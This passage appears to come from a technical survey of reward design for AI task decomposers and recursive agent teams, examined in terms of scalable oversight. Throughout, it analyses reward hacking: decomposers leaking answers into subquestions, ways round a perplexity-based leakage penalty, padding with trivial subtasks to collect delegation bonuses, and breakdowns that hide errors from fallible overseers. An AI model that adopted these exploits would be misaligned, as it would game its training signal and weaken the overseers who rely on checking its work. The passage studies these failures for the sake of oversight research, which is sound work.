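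The same decomposer helped all four reasoners, although it had trained with only one of them. Labiad and colleagues' hints also transferred, raising the share of problems a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved from 26.2% to 34.3%. This is more transfer than the list experiments would suggest, since the training there was specific to one solver. Advice in ordinary language about a math problem probably carries over between models more easily than a list of numbers tuned to one small synthesizer.

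Chen and colleagues noticed that some solutions written with the sub-questions reached the right answer without being rigorous, because they skipped cases that the sub-questions hadn't covered. The full method had two safeguards. It used sub-questions only on hard problems, and it changed the prompt in a way meant to keep the borrowed solutions separate. It scored 35.4% on the four problem sets. Without both safeguards, accuracy fell to 28.9%, below the 30.4% from training with no sub-questions at all. The sub-questions steered the solver's attention, and the outcome reward didn't penalise what they left out as long as the answer was right.

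### When the subquestion is the solution

In one example from the paper, a class has 50 students. 28 take part in a mathematics competition, 21 are in the science club and 6 do neither, and the question is how many do both. The version of the decomposer trained on single attempts, without the format reward, solved the problem and put the whole solution in one "subquestion". It subtracted 6 from 50 to get 44, wrote out the formula for overlapping sets, and concluded that the answer is 5.

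This is *answer leakage*, the main way to exploit an outcome reward. A solver that reads the right answer will usually repeat it, so a breakdown that contains the right answer has a value close to 1. If the decomposer can solve the problem itself with probability $q$, it can get a reward of about $q$ by putting its answer in the breakdown. That beats an honest breakdown $d$ whenever $q > V(d)$. The incentive to leak is therefore greatest when the decomposer is much stronger than the solver, as is usual in scalable oversight.

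Leakage doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, but it defeats the purpose of checking the parts. Suppose a decomposer has read the whole sixty-page contract and wrongly decided that clause 9 caps everything the company could owe. It might then write the subtask "Given that clause 9 caps all liability, can the company afford the cap?" The sub-answer can be correct, but an overseer who checks it learns nothing about whether the cap applies, because the decomposer settled that question before writing the subtask.

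The A²D example doesn't show which change caused the leak, because that run differed from the full method in both rewards. Chen and colleagues credit the format reward with teaching the decomposer to write proper lists of sub-questions. But the format rules only require that the output opens with the right tag, has no more than one opening tag per sub-question and is longer than ten characters. As printed, the written-out solution meets all three requirements. Chen and colleagues also searched the full method's sub-questions for giveaway phrases such as "Answer:" and "Answer is" and found none, but the written-out solution doesn't contain those phrases either.

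The full method's sub-questions for the same problem have the opposite fault. The first asks how to manipulate the given information "to apply principles of set theory for a solution", and the second asks how to use the conditions to set up equations between the sets. Both would fit almost any problem about two overlapping groups, and neither has a definite answer that an overseer could check. Chen and colleagues regard the vagueness as an advantage because it leaves the reasoner free to explore, and it may be one for their purpose. But both outputs fail for oversight, even though both received the outcome reward.

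Leakage isn't inevitable. Labiad and colleagues asked a model whether each hint stated the right answer or an equivalent value, and it flagged 0.44% of hints, spread over 3% of problems, which is far too few to explain a gain of 20 points. There were correct answers to leak, since a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to answer the same problems directly got 16.3% of them right on a single attempt, while the large model with hints got 2.2%. The instruction not to solve the problem and the short training run may both have kept answers out of the hints. However, the audit counted a hint as clean even if it gave away the method or part of the setup, as long as it didn't state the final value.

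They also tested whether the content of the hints mattered by giving each problem the hints for a different problem. The share solved dropped from 39.2% to 23.9%, about what generic advice such as "work backwards" achieved, so most of the benefit came from hints being specific to the problem. Swapping breakdowns between problems would similarly show whether a solver uses them at all, though a breakdown that leaks the answer would easily pass this test.

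### Penalising leaks

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, added a leakage penalty to the reward. Their decomposer, which they call a refiner, rewrites a question $x$ as a more explicit question $x'$ that often spells out the steps. Frozen solvers answer $x'$, and the refiner earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. The penalty measures how much easier the right answer becomes to predict after the rewrite.

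It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model. If the answer $y^*$ has $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words), its perplexity after question $q$ is

$$\text{PPL}(y^* \mid q) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{L}\log P(y^* \mid q)\right).$$

For a one-token answer this is 1 divided by the answer's probability, so an answer with a probability of 4% has a perplexity of 25, and a certain one has a perplexity of 1. A separate judge model computes the perplexity before and after the rewrite. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

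$$R = \mathbb{1}[\hat y = y^*] - \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x')} > 5\right],$$

where $\hat y$ is the solver's answer and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A right answer after a detected leak therefore earns nothing, and a wrong one earns −1.

In one test, the question was how many real roots an equation has, and the answer was 7. The perplexity of "7" was 35.8 after the original question. Adding "It can be shown that the answer is seven" cut it to 1.10, a ratio of 32.6. Disguised versions of the answer triggered the penalty too. For example, stating that the answer equals $2^3 - 1$ gave a ratio of 17.5.

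When Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty, accuracy rose faster at first and then declined, as one would expect from a refiner that learns to leak answers and is then given new problems it can't solve. Final accuracy was 0.6 to 2.2 points lower than with the penalty, across three solvers and two sets of problems. With the penalty, one refiner improved nine solvers by 1.7 to 7.2 points on average, including models of around 70 billion parameters, after training with solvers of at most 4 billion.

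The penalty still misses several kinds of leak:

- *Some outright leaks.* At the chosen threshold of 5, the test caught about 87% of leaks that Zhou and colleagues planted. Those leaks weren't optimised to avoid detection, and leaks that emerge during reinforcement learning would be.
- *Large but partial help.* In the roots example, a rewrite could raise the probability of "7" from about 3% to 13% without crossing the threshold.
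- *Answers that were easy to guess.* Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can't exceed the original perplexity. If the judge gives a one-token answer a probability of 20% or more at the start, even stating it outright can't trigger the penalty. That covers most yes-or-no questions, including whether a contract contains a ruinous clause.
- *Wrong answers.* The formula only measures how predictable the right answer becomes. A refiner that leaks a wrong answer gets no penalty beyond the lost reward.

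The refiner can also do the hard part of a task and give the solver the result as a fact. In an example that Zhou and colleagues present as a success, the original question showed a computer procedure and asked which call would demonstrate that it doesn't work. The refiner rewrote the question to include what the bug was and what kind of test case would expose it. The rewrite named none of the answer options, but the refiner had already done most of the reasoning. An overseer who wanted to check the result would have to find the bug independently, because the rewritten question presents the diagnosis as fact.

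### The final check has to be trustworthy

Everything so far assumes that a program can check the final answer against the right one. Even then, the check doesn't show how the solver reached it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reached the right answer through a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or testing candidates until one fits. The shortcut rate was 2.2% on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on Olympiad-level ones and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. They treat these figures as lower bounds because their detector found only about 61% of the cases that human experts had labelled as shortcuts.

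Some shortcuts aren't a problem for oversight. In one of their cases, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, and it searched near the sixth root until the product matched. This skipped the number theory the question was meant to test, but anyone can multiply the six primes to confirm the answer. A more worrying shortcut is to recall a plausible formula and check only that it fits some of the conditions. An outcome reward scores both shortcuts the same. If shortcuts become more common as problems get harder, a right answer is weaker evidence of a good breakdown on the harder problems, where a good breakdown matters most.

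The larger difficulty is that no program can supply the correct answer for the tasks that motivate oversight. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) notes that research agents that answer short factual questions can train on verifiable answers, while those that write long reports have no reference answer to train against. Zhou and colleagues likewise name rewards for tasks without verifiable answers as an open problem for their method.

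Suppose people judge the final answer instead. The reward for a breakdown is then the probability that the overseer accepts the answer:

$$P(\text{accept}) = P(\text{right})\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) + P(\text{wrong})\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

Training can raise this by making answers right more often or by making wrong answers more acceptable. The two kinds of contract breakdown from earlier show how training can favor the second. The numbers are invented averages over many contracts.

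| Breakdown | Answer right | Overseer accepts right answers | Overseer accepts wrong answers | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause by clause | 40% | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |
| Limits, exceptions, definitions, triggers | 60% | 90% | 20% | 0.62 |

The second breakdown is right more often but gets a lower reward, because the overseer catches most of its mistakes. If a program checks the final answer, the reward does not depend on whether the breakdown is checkable. But if a fallible person does the checking, the reward can penalise checkability, since each exposed error lowers the decomposer's reward. The decomposer then learns to produce convincing answers, and people's tendency to accept such answers from trained models makes this worse.

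A partial check can help somewhat. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training with checks that can reliably reject some bad answers but can't confirm that an answer is good, such as basic software tests, format rules, and a language model that searches for specific errors. For the contract, a program could reject any answer that misquotes a definition or cites a nonexistent clause. These checks would remove careless mistakes, but the clause-by-clause answer would pass them all because everything it cites is real.

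A weak final check can affect other models besides the one trained on it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that one agent can pass the habit of cheating on tests to other agents through the plans it writes.

### Training on checkable tasks and hoping for transfer

One option is to train the decomposer on tasks whose answers can be checked and then use it on tasks whose answers can't. This might work because spelling out definitions, separating conditions and looking for exceptions are useful in both mathematics and contracts, so a decomposer could learn these habits in mathematics and apply them to contracts. The refiner of Zhou and colleagues gives some support. Its reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, but it raised a small solver's accuracy from 43.8% to 46.1% on a broad test that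 includes law and biology. That test still had right answers, though, so the result shows transfer to new subjects but not to tasks whose answers can't be checked.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer from checkable to open-ended tasks more directly, using whole models instead of decomposers. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, using a program to check the answers, and another on ordinary chat requests, using a reward model that predicts human preferences without being given a correct answer. They measured how often a judge model preferred each copy's replies on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, adjusting for length.

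The untrained model won 4.3% of comparisons. Training on mathematics with checked answers raised this to 29.9%, and training on chat requests raised it to 61.2%. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, reached only 30.3%. Training on checkable questions therefore did transfer to chat requests, but the win rate levelled off at about half of what direct training achieved. Some of the initial gain may also have come from a base model learning to answer requests at all, and a decomposer built on a finished assistant wouldn't get that gain.

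AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, and the reward model trains for almost the same thing, so both may score a persuasive but wrong reply highly. The results therefore don't show that a reward model solves the problem. They do show that training on checked mathematics doesn't teach a model everything people like in an answer, but not how well that training teaches it to be right when nobody can check.

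Two other experiments suggest that some learned behaviors do transfer between short and long answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models trained to refuse short questions they couldn't answer. When asked for long factual texts, one of these models declined about 30% of the time instead of making unsupported claims. This is more useful for oversight than a higher win rate, although a refusal isn't always the right response. In the opposite direction, *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on long research questions alone raised accuracy on short, checkable ones by 3.3 points.

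None of these studies trained a decomposer on checkable tasks and then measured whether its breakdowns helped an overseer on uncheckable ones. There is reason to expect weaker results from that experiment than from the ones above, because only what the original reward selected for can transfer. On mathematics problems with known answers, the reward selects breakdowns that help a solver finish, and the A²D examples show that these can be too vague to check or can contain the whole solution. In the list experiments, Zenkner and colleagues saw the training reward keep rising while subgoals became useless on new tasks. Even if everything a decomposer learned from mathematics transferred to contracts, its breakdowns might not expose errors, because its training never rewarded that.

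A fair test would be to give contracts with planted flaws to two decomposers, one trained on mathematics and one untrained, and compare how many wrong conclusions the overseer catches with each. Higher solver accuracy alone wouldn't show that the training helps the overseer, because leaked answers could also raise accuracy.

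## Dividing credit among subtasks

Suppose a program could mark the answer to the contract question. The answer "no harmful clause" would earn 0, but the run could have gone wrong in different places:

- The decomposer went clause by clause, and the solver answered every subtask correctly.
- The decomposer asked about limits, exceptions, definitions and triggers, but the solver lost track of a definition.
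- The breakdown and the sub-answers were all good, but the recombination step ignored one of them.

The outcome reward is the same for all three runs, so training makes the good breakdown less likely along with the clause-by-clause one, even though the breakdown was at fault in only one run. Good breakdowns succeed more often, so these errors partly average out over many runs, but learning is slow and the solver's weaknesses distort it. Working out which decision in a long process deserves the reward or the blame is called *credit assignment*.

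Zhang lists eight kinds of unit that can receive credit when language models work in teams, from a single token up to the whole team. Of the 84 works Zhang surveys, 23 assign credit to individual agents and eight to the orchestrator. Only one explicitly estimates how changing a particular message would have affected the result. Zhang also calls the orchestrator's decisions to create agents non-identifiable, meaning that the observed rewards don't determine how much each decision contributed. Any practical method therefore needs another source of information, and the methods below differ mostly in which source they use.

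### Scoring the plan before anyone answers it

Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), in *DecomposeR*, keep the final answer out of the planner's reward. Their system writes long research reports from web searches. They note that a low score for the report could mean either a weak plan carried out faithfully or a strong plan carried out badly.

The plan is a graph with three kinds of node. A search node holds a web query, an aggregate node holds instructions for a short report on part of the question, and a single answer node combines everything. Arrows show which outputs feed into which nodes, and one search can supply several short reports. The planner writes a first graph, then revises it using the search results. The answerer then writes the short reports and the final one. The planner and answerer both use Qwen3-8B, each with its own small set of added weights.

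If $G$ is the revised graph, the planner's reward is

$$R_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{1}[G \text{ is valid}]\,(0.40\,C + 0.30\,Q + 0.30\,E).$$

$C$ measures coverage. Before training, a strong language model wrote a *rubric* for each question, a weighted list of what a good report should cover. For each item in the rubric, a program finds the text in the plan that is most similar in meaning, then averages these similarities. $Q$ rewards search queries that match the rubric and differ from one another. $E$ rewards structure: several distinct reports feeding the answer, searches that serve more than one report, reports that combine more than one input, and more searches.

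For counts, $E$ uses $f(k) = 1 - 1/k$, which is 0 for one item, 0.5 for two and 0.75 for four. Through this term, a second search adds 0.03 to the total reward, while a tenth adds less than 0.001. This discourages a planner from padding its plan with searches.

After training the planner, Hussain and colleagues keep its plans fixed and train the answerer on them. Half of the answerer's reward depends on whether each short report covers the points the plan assigned to it. The other half combines a model's rubric score for the final report with the share of each short report's words that reappear there.

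The table compares this staged training with joint training, in which a single reward for the final answer updates both roles at once. In the lower rows, GPT-4.1 carries out every plan, so differences between those rows come from the plans.

| Planner and answerer | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both trained by imitation only | 36.3 | 39.1 | 63.8 |
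| Joint training | 37.1 | 38.3 | 66.9 |
| Staged training | 41.8 | 42.0 | 71.4 |
| Imitation-only planner, GPT-4.1 answers | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Joint planner, GPT-4.1 answers | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Staged planner, GPT-4.1 answers | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |
| Prompted GPT-5 planner, GPT-4.1 answers | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

Swapping in a fixed answerer is a good test of credit assignment. With the fixed answerer, the staged planner still beat the joint one by 2.3 to 3.9 points, so it learned to write better plans, about as good as those of a much larger model. However, the two versions differed in reward as well as schedule, because nothing scored the joint version's plans directly, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from separating the roles and how much came from the extra information in the rubrics.

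Without the structure term, scores fell to 34.1, 35.8 and 66.3, the first two lower than with imitation alone. The planner had drifted towards simpler graphs with less integration between branches.

The most interesting result for oversight came when Hussain and colleagues stopped rewarding the answerer for reusing its short reports in the final one. The final scores fell by only 0.7 to 1.3 points, but the overlap between the short reports and the final one fell from 0.82 to 0.61, as the answerer increasingly ignored the short reports and wrote the final one from scratch. An overseer who had checked all the short reports would then know much less about the final one, and the benchmark scores would barely reveal the change. Word overlap is a crude measure of whether an answer depends on its parts, but few of the other rewards in this area measure that dependence at all.

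A rubric can have the same gaps as a reference decomposition, and even without gaps, similarity of meaning is a loose test. A query about limits on liability would probably match "exceptions to the limits on liability" quite well, even though it leaves out the exceptions. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that such matching can give too much credit to similar but incomplete content.

### Rewarding a parent for its children's success

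A rubric written in advance can cover the original question, but not the subtasks that a model invents as it works. This is a bigger problem for recursive agents, which can delegate parts of a task to new copies of themselves, and those copies can do the same. A run then forms a tree. The *root* has the original task, an agent that delegates is a *parent*, and the agents it creates are its *children*.

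Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train one model to play every role in the tree. Let $s(X)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how well an agent did its own task $X$, and let $C(X)$ be the set of subtasks it gave to its children. The agent's reward is

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c).$$

The second term is a delegation bonus, and it is zero if the agent has no children. Suppose $\lambda = 0.4$ and three of four children succeed. The bonus is $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.3$, so the parent gets 1.3 if it succeeds at its own task and 0.3 if it fails.

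To turn rewards into updates, Gandhi and colleagues run the same root task several times and subtract from each agent's reward the average root reward in the other runs. Suppose the roots in four runs score 1, 0, 0 and 1, with $\lambda = 0$. In the second run, the baseline is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$, so the failed root gets an advantage of −0.67, but a child that did its own subtask correctly gets +0.33. If every agent received the root's reward instead, training would also discourage the child's correct work.

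Children can also greatly outnumber roots, so each level of the tree gets the same total weight. In a batch with 8 roots and 72 children, each root would have a weight of 5 and each child about 0.56.

Crediting each agent for its own subtask and giving each level equal weight both helped in TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game where making one item can require making several others first. With equal weighting, the model solved 89% of test tasks when agents were credited for their own subtasks, and 79% when they were credited with the root agent's result. Without equal weighting, it solved 75% and 61%, respectively.

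### What the recursive agents achieved

In the main experiments on the crafting game, the recursive agent solved 95% of tasks and a single agent solved 24% when both could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time. A larger limit narrowed the gap to 96% against 73%. On the hardest tasks, which needed longer chains of crafting than any in training, the gap was still wide, at 88% against 20%.

The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. On Oolong-Real, which asks questions about very long game transcripts, the recursive agent scored 0.320 on average and the single agent 0.203. The single agent couldn't fit a whole transcript into its memory during training and had learned to search for keywords instead. On 50 web research questions from DeepDive, the recursive agent got 40% right and the single agent 24%. On the questions both solved, the recursive agent took about 18 times as long, because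 most subtasks had to wait for earlier ones.

These results provide little evidence about the delegation bonus. Gandhi and colleagues switched it off ($\lambda = 0$) on TextCraft-Synth and DeepDive because they found it most useful when a model starts out delegating too little. They used it only on Oolong-Real, with $\lambda = 0.4$. On the other two, agents learned to delegate from success at their own tasks.

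The source of $s$ also varied. In the crafting game, a program can check whether a child made the right item. On Oolong-Real and DeepDive, the children's rewards depended on GPT-5-mini's judgment of whether each child had succeeded.

### Trivial subtasks and missing ones

Gandhi and colleagues also tested a bonus based on the number of successful children instead of the average. The agent learned to create many children for easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and after step 40 the success rate on the actual tasks collapsed. Training with the average stayed stable.

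The following invented cases show why. All use $\lambda = 0.4$ and leave out the parent's own success.

| Subtasks given to children | Successes | Bonus from the average | Bonus from the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four useful ones, one of them hard | 3 of 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| The same four plus four trivial ones | 7 of 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| The same four without the hard one | 3 of 3 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
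| A single trivial one | 1 of 1 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

If the bonus is based on the number of successful subtasks, each success adds 0.4 and the total has no limit. Using the average success rate instead caps the bonus at 0.4, so a hundred trivial subtasks add no more than a single one would. But the average still rewards easy subtasks, because adding trivial ones alongside a hard one raises the bonus a little, and removing the hard one raises it further.

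In the contract example, the hard subtask is probably the one about definitions, which is also the one that exposes the trap. The parent's own success counts for more than the bonus, so if a program can check the final answer, the parent loses reward whenever dropping the subtask makes that answer wrong. The bonus matters when the final result would be the same with or without the subtask, or when the check on the final answer is weak. The parent then earns the most reward by asking questions that its children can certainly answer.

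### Success criteria fixed before the work starts

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) build on this method. They object that a pass-or-fail label doesn't distinguish a clean solution from a barely adequate one, that judging every agent takes a lot of compute, and that solving a subtask doesn't show it was the right subtask to create. Their method, SERA, trains the same model to solve subtasks, judge them and split tasks, with a separate reward for each.

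When a parent delegates a subtask, it also writes a rubric for it:

1. The parent writes several success criteria, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1.
2. The rubric is frozen before the child starts, so the parent can't fit the criteria to what the child turns out to do.
3. The child does the subtask.
4. A separate call to the same model reads the child's work and decides whether it completed the subtask ($g = 1$) or not ($g = 0$). It also gives each criterion a score $c_j$ between 0 and 1.

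The child's reward is

$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j.$$

Suppose a child has to list every passage that weakens the contract's liability cap. The parent might give a weight of 0.3 to citing clause numbers, 0.5 to checking the definitions as well as the main clauses, and 0.2 to quoting the exact words. A child that does the first and last perfectly but scores 0.4 on the second gets $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7$. If it stops before producing a usable list, it gets 0. The root's reward still comes from an outside check of the whole task.

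The obvious danger is that the model writes easy rubrics and then scores itself generously. Lyu and colleagues therefore don't train rubric writing on the task reward, since the solving and judging abilities share the same parameters and could drift together towards high scores for poor work. Instead, they copy the situation at the moment of delegation and run the same subtask eight times. A program or an outside model labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The frozen rubric then scores all eight. For a success with score $s_+$ and a failure with score $s_-$, the loss is

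$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta - (s_+ - s_-)\bigr),$$

averaged over all such pairs. It is zero when each success outscores each failure by at least the margin $\delta$. With an invented margin of 0.2, a success scored at 0.7 and a failure scored at 0.6 give a loss of 0.1. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to rank and the group is skipped.

The labels are used only to train the rubric writer. On the harder of the two benchmarks, this required about 36,000 calls to an outside judge, compared with about 148,000 for Gandhi and colleagues' method. The reduction is useful when the judge is a model, but 36,000 would still be an enormous number of judgements to ask of human experts.

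### Counting leaves

For the decision to split a task, SERA uses a *leaf-coverage reward*. A leaf is an agent with no children. If a delegation $e$ creates a branch containing $L(e)$ of the tree's $L$ leaves, and the root scores $R$, the reward is

$$r_e = R \cdot \frac{L(e)}{L}.$$

Only the words that specify the delegated goal receive this reward. A delegation gets nothing if the tree fails. If the tree succeeds, the delegation gets more reward when its branch contains more of the leaves.

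The formula measures the shape of the tree, not the amount of work in each part. If a successful tree has four leaves and two are under delegation $e$, then $r_e = 2/4 = 0.5$. If the agents in that branch split the same work among six leaves instead of two, the reward rises to $6/8 = 0.75$. The other branch's share falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although its work is unchanged. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that all leaves count equally and suggest weighting them by importance.

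A root can get a high score even more simply by handing its entire task to one child. That delegation gets a coverage of 1, since every leaf is in the child's branch, while a root that divides the task evenly among four children gets 0.25 for each delegation. The formula therefore can't be a general measure of a good split, because it gives its highest score to not splitting. Lyu and colleagues don't report that their model learned to hand off whole tasks, and the requirement that the root succeed limits how far a model can take this.

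### Which parts of SERA helped

The experiments used Qwen3-4B on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which agents share ingredients and tools, so two of them may need the only knife. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three random seeds. RAO is Gandhi and colleagues' method without the delegation bonus. Its score is lower here than in their paper, partly because Lyu and colleagues added a harder level and allowed fewer layers of delegation.

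| Method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAO | 68.93 | 51.93 |
| RAO with coverage reward | 68.93 | 51.33 |
| RAO with rubric training | 72.47 | 45.62 |
| Rubric scores as rewards, no rubric training | 72.26 | 51.10 |
| Rubric scores as rewards, with rubric training | 74.84 | 60.26 |
| Full SERA, which adds the coverage reward | 74.31 | 65.07 |

Most of the gain depended on both training the model to write rubrics and using the scores as rewards. On TextWorld-Sync, rubrics from a model without this training did no better than pass-or-fail labels, while rubrics from a trained model added about nine points. Training the model to write rubrics without using the scores as rewards made the agent worse on that benchmark.

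The evidence for the coverage reward is weaker. The reward added 4.81 points on TextWorld-Sync and lost 0.53 on TextCraft-Synth. When added to RAO alone, it changed the results by 0.00 and −0.60 points, respectively. The gain on TextWorld-Sync was concentrated in the hardest tasks, where success rose from 5.43% to 22.86%, but success on medium tasks fell from 92.57% to 84.95%. The full method's average had a standard deviation of 3.48 points across seeds, so some of the 4.81-point gain could be chance. Rewarding large branches may help when subtasks depend on each other, as Lyu and colleagues argue, but three seeds on one benchmark aren't enough to be confident.

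Some other methods for learning rubrics reward a rubric for spreading out its scores, which requires no labels. When Lyu and colleagues added this reward on TextCraft-Synth, success fell from 74.84% to 65.77%. A rubric that gives 0.9 to successes and 0.1 to failures has the same spread as one that does the reverse, so training still needs outside labels to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

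The trained rubrics also helped after training. When the agent tried each subtask in two ways and kept the attempt with the higher rubric score, success on TextWorld-Sync rose from 65.07% to 67.50%. The same procedure did not improve the untrained model's results. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model on two artificial games, and they note that self-scoring could still diverge from real success when outside checks are rarer or less reliable.

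Even a perfectly trained rubric measures success at the subtask *as the parent worded it*. If the subtask is to decide whether clause 31 is harmful on its own, a careful "no" deserves a high score. Rubric training would make the model better at recognising careful answers to that question, but would not train it to set a different subtask.

### Kimi's temporary bonuses

Moonshot avoided part of the problem by training only the orchestrator and keeping the other agents fixed. *Kimi K2.5* explains that the final answer can be right even if some agents made mistakes, or wrong even if some did well. The orchestrator treats the fixed agents' replies as information from its environment, and no reward has to be divided among them. To save compute, Moonshot started with small agents and moved to larger ones later.

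The orchestrator's reward for an answer $y$ to task $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

$r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the result of the whole task. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating agents, to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse. An orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to delegate may do worse with agents than alone, so training only on results can lead it to stop using them before it has learned how. $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share of subtasks that the agents finish, and it guards against the spurious parallelism described earlier.

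Both bonuses would distort the final behaviour if they stayed in the reward throughout training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the orchestrator gets a task right 80% of the time alone and 60% of the time with helpers, and that it can collect 0.2 from each bonus by delegating. Its expected reward is 0.8 alone and $0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0$ with helpers, so it learns to delegate even though this makes it less accurate. Moonshot therefore reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, after which the orchestrator earns 0.8 alone and only 0.6 with helpers. Luo and colleagues faded out their similarity rewards in much the same way. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) also adds terms for parallel calls, tool variety, correct format and efficiency to its reward for right answers.

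Removing a bonus takes away the incentive but not necessarily the habit. An orchestrator that creates needless agents loses nothing under $r_{\text{perf}}$ if they don't affect the answer. Moonshot does limit running time, which it measures in *critical steps*. Stage $t$ of a run costs

$$m_t + \max(n_{t,1},\ n_{t,2},\ \dots)$$

critical steps, where $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, usually one, and $n_{t,i}$ is the number taken by agent $i$. The total for the run is the sum over its stages, so only the slowest agent in each stage counts. If three agents take 8, 10 and 12 steps, the stage costs 13. Adding five agents that take two steps each still costs 13, so this limit gives the orchestrator no reason to create them but doesn't penalise them either.

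Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, when working as a team of agents, and 60.6% when working alone. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts, the team scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the team was 3 to 4.5 times faster. Part of the BrowseComp gain probably came from giving each agent a fresh memory, because a single agent that cleared old material from its memory reached 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the team. These comparisons don't show how much each term of the reward contributed.

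*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. Kimi's result may reflect a leftover habit of creating agents, but it isn't strong evidence of one because the test barred every orchestrator from doing the work itself. A model judge also consistently scored the orchestrators lower on recombining results than on splitting or delegating tasks. None of Kimi's temporary bonuses rewards recombination, so it can improve only through the score for the whole task.

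### The contract under these rewards

Together, these methods reward correct final answers, coverage of a model-written rubric, success at subtasks, the shape of the tree, and the use of parallel agents. The two contract breakdowns illustrate how these rewards relate to checkability. Suppose the solver loses track of definitions, and both breakdowns lead to the wrong answer. The clause-by-clause breakdown has forty subtasks, all answered correctly as worded. The other has four subtasks in sequence, one of which fails. Each subtask takes five steps.

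| Measure | Clause by clause | Limits, exceptions, definitions, triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation bonus, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of subtasks finished | 100% | 100% |
| Agents working at once | 40 | 1 |
| Critical steps | 6 | 24 |
| Leaf-coverage reward | 0 | 0 |
| Can an overseer find the error by checking the parts? | no | yes |

Every measure scores the breakdown that hides the error at least as high as the other one. DecomposeR's structure term would count against the clause-by-clause list, because none of the list's subtasks combines two clauses. But the term rewards connections whether or not they matter, so a plan that joined clauses at random could also score well.

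A reliable check on the final answer would correct much of this over many contracts, because the second breakdown leads a competent solver to the right answer more often. Tasks that need oversight lack this check. Even where it exists, it rewards right answers but doesn't reward making wrong ones easy to correct.

None of these rewards measures whether a person could check the result, and the experiments only counted solved tasks or scored finished reports. Assigning blame during training also doesn't enable the person who later reads the output to do the same. SERA can recognise a poor attempt at a subtask by comparing eight attempts with known outcomes, but an overseer usually sees one attempt and doesn't know its outcome.

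## Asking people which breakdown looks better

When a developer has no reference breakdowns and no program can check the final answer, people can still compare two breakdowns of the same task and say which seems better. This is a *plausibility rating*, meaning that people judge how good the breakdowns seem without carrying out either one. Developers already use comparisons like this to train chat assistants, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

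### From votes to a reward

Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers first fit a *reward model* that predicts people's choices. It reads a task $x$ and a breakdown $d$ and outputs a score $r(x, d)$. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring breakdown $A$ to breakdown $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

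$$P(d_A \succ d_B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,d_A) - r(x,\,d_B))}}.$$

This is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the score of $A$ rises further above the other. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The decomposer then trains on $r$ as its reward.

Suppose 100 people compare two breakdowns of the contract question, and 75 of them prefer the clause-by-clause list to the one that traces limits, exceptions and definitions. If the reward model scores the list at 1.3 and the other breakdown at 0.5, it predicts that $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 69\%$ of people will choose the list. Fitting the model to these choices widens the gap between the scores to $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$, which raises the prediction to 75%. Whenever the decomposer proposes both breakdowns, the list gets a reward 1.10 higher,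 and the update makes the decomposer more likely to produce it.

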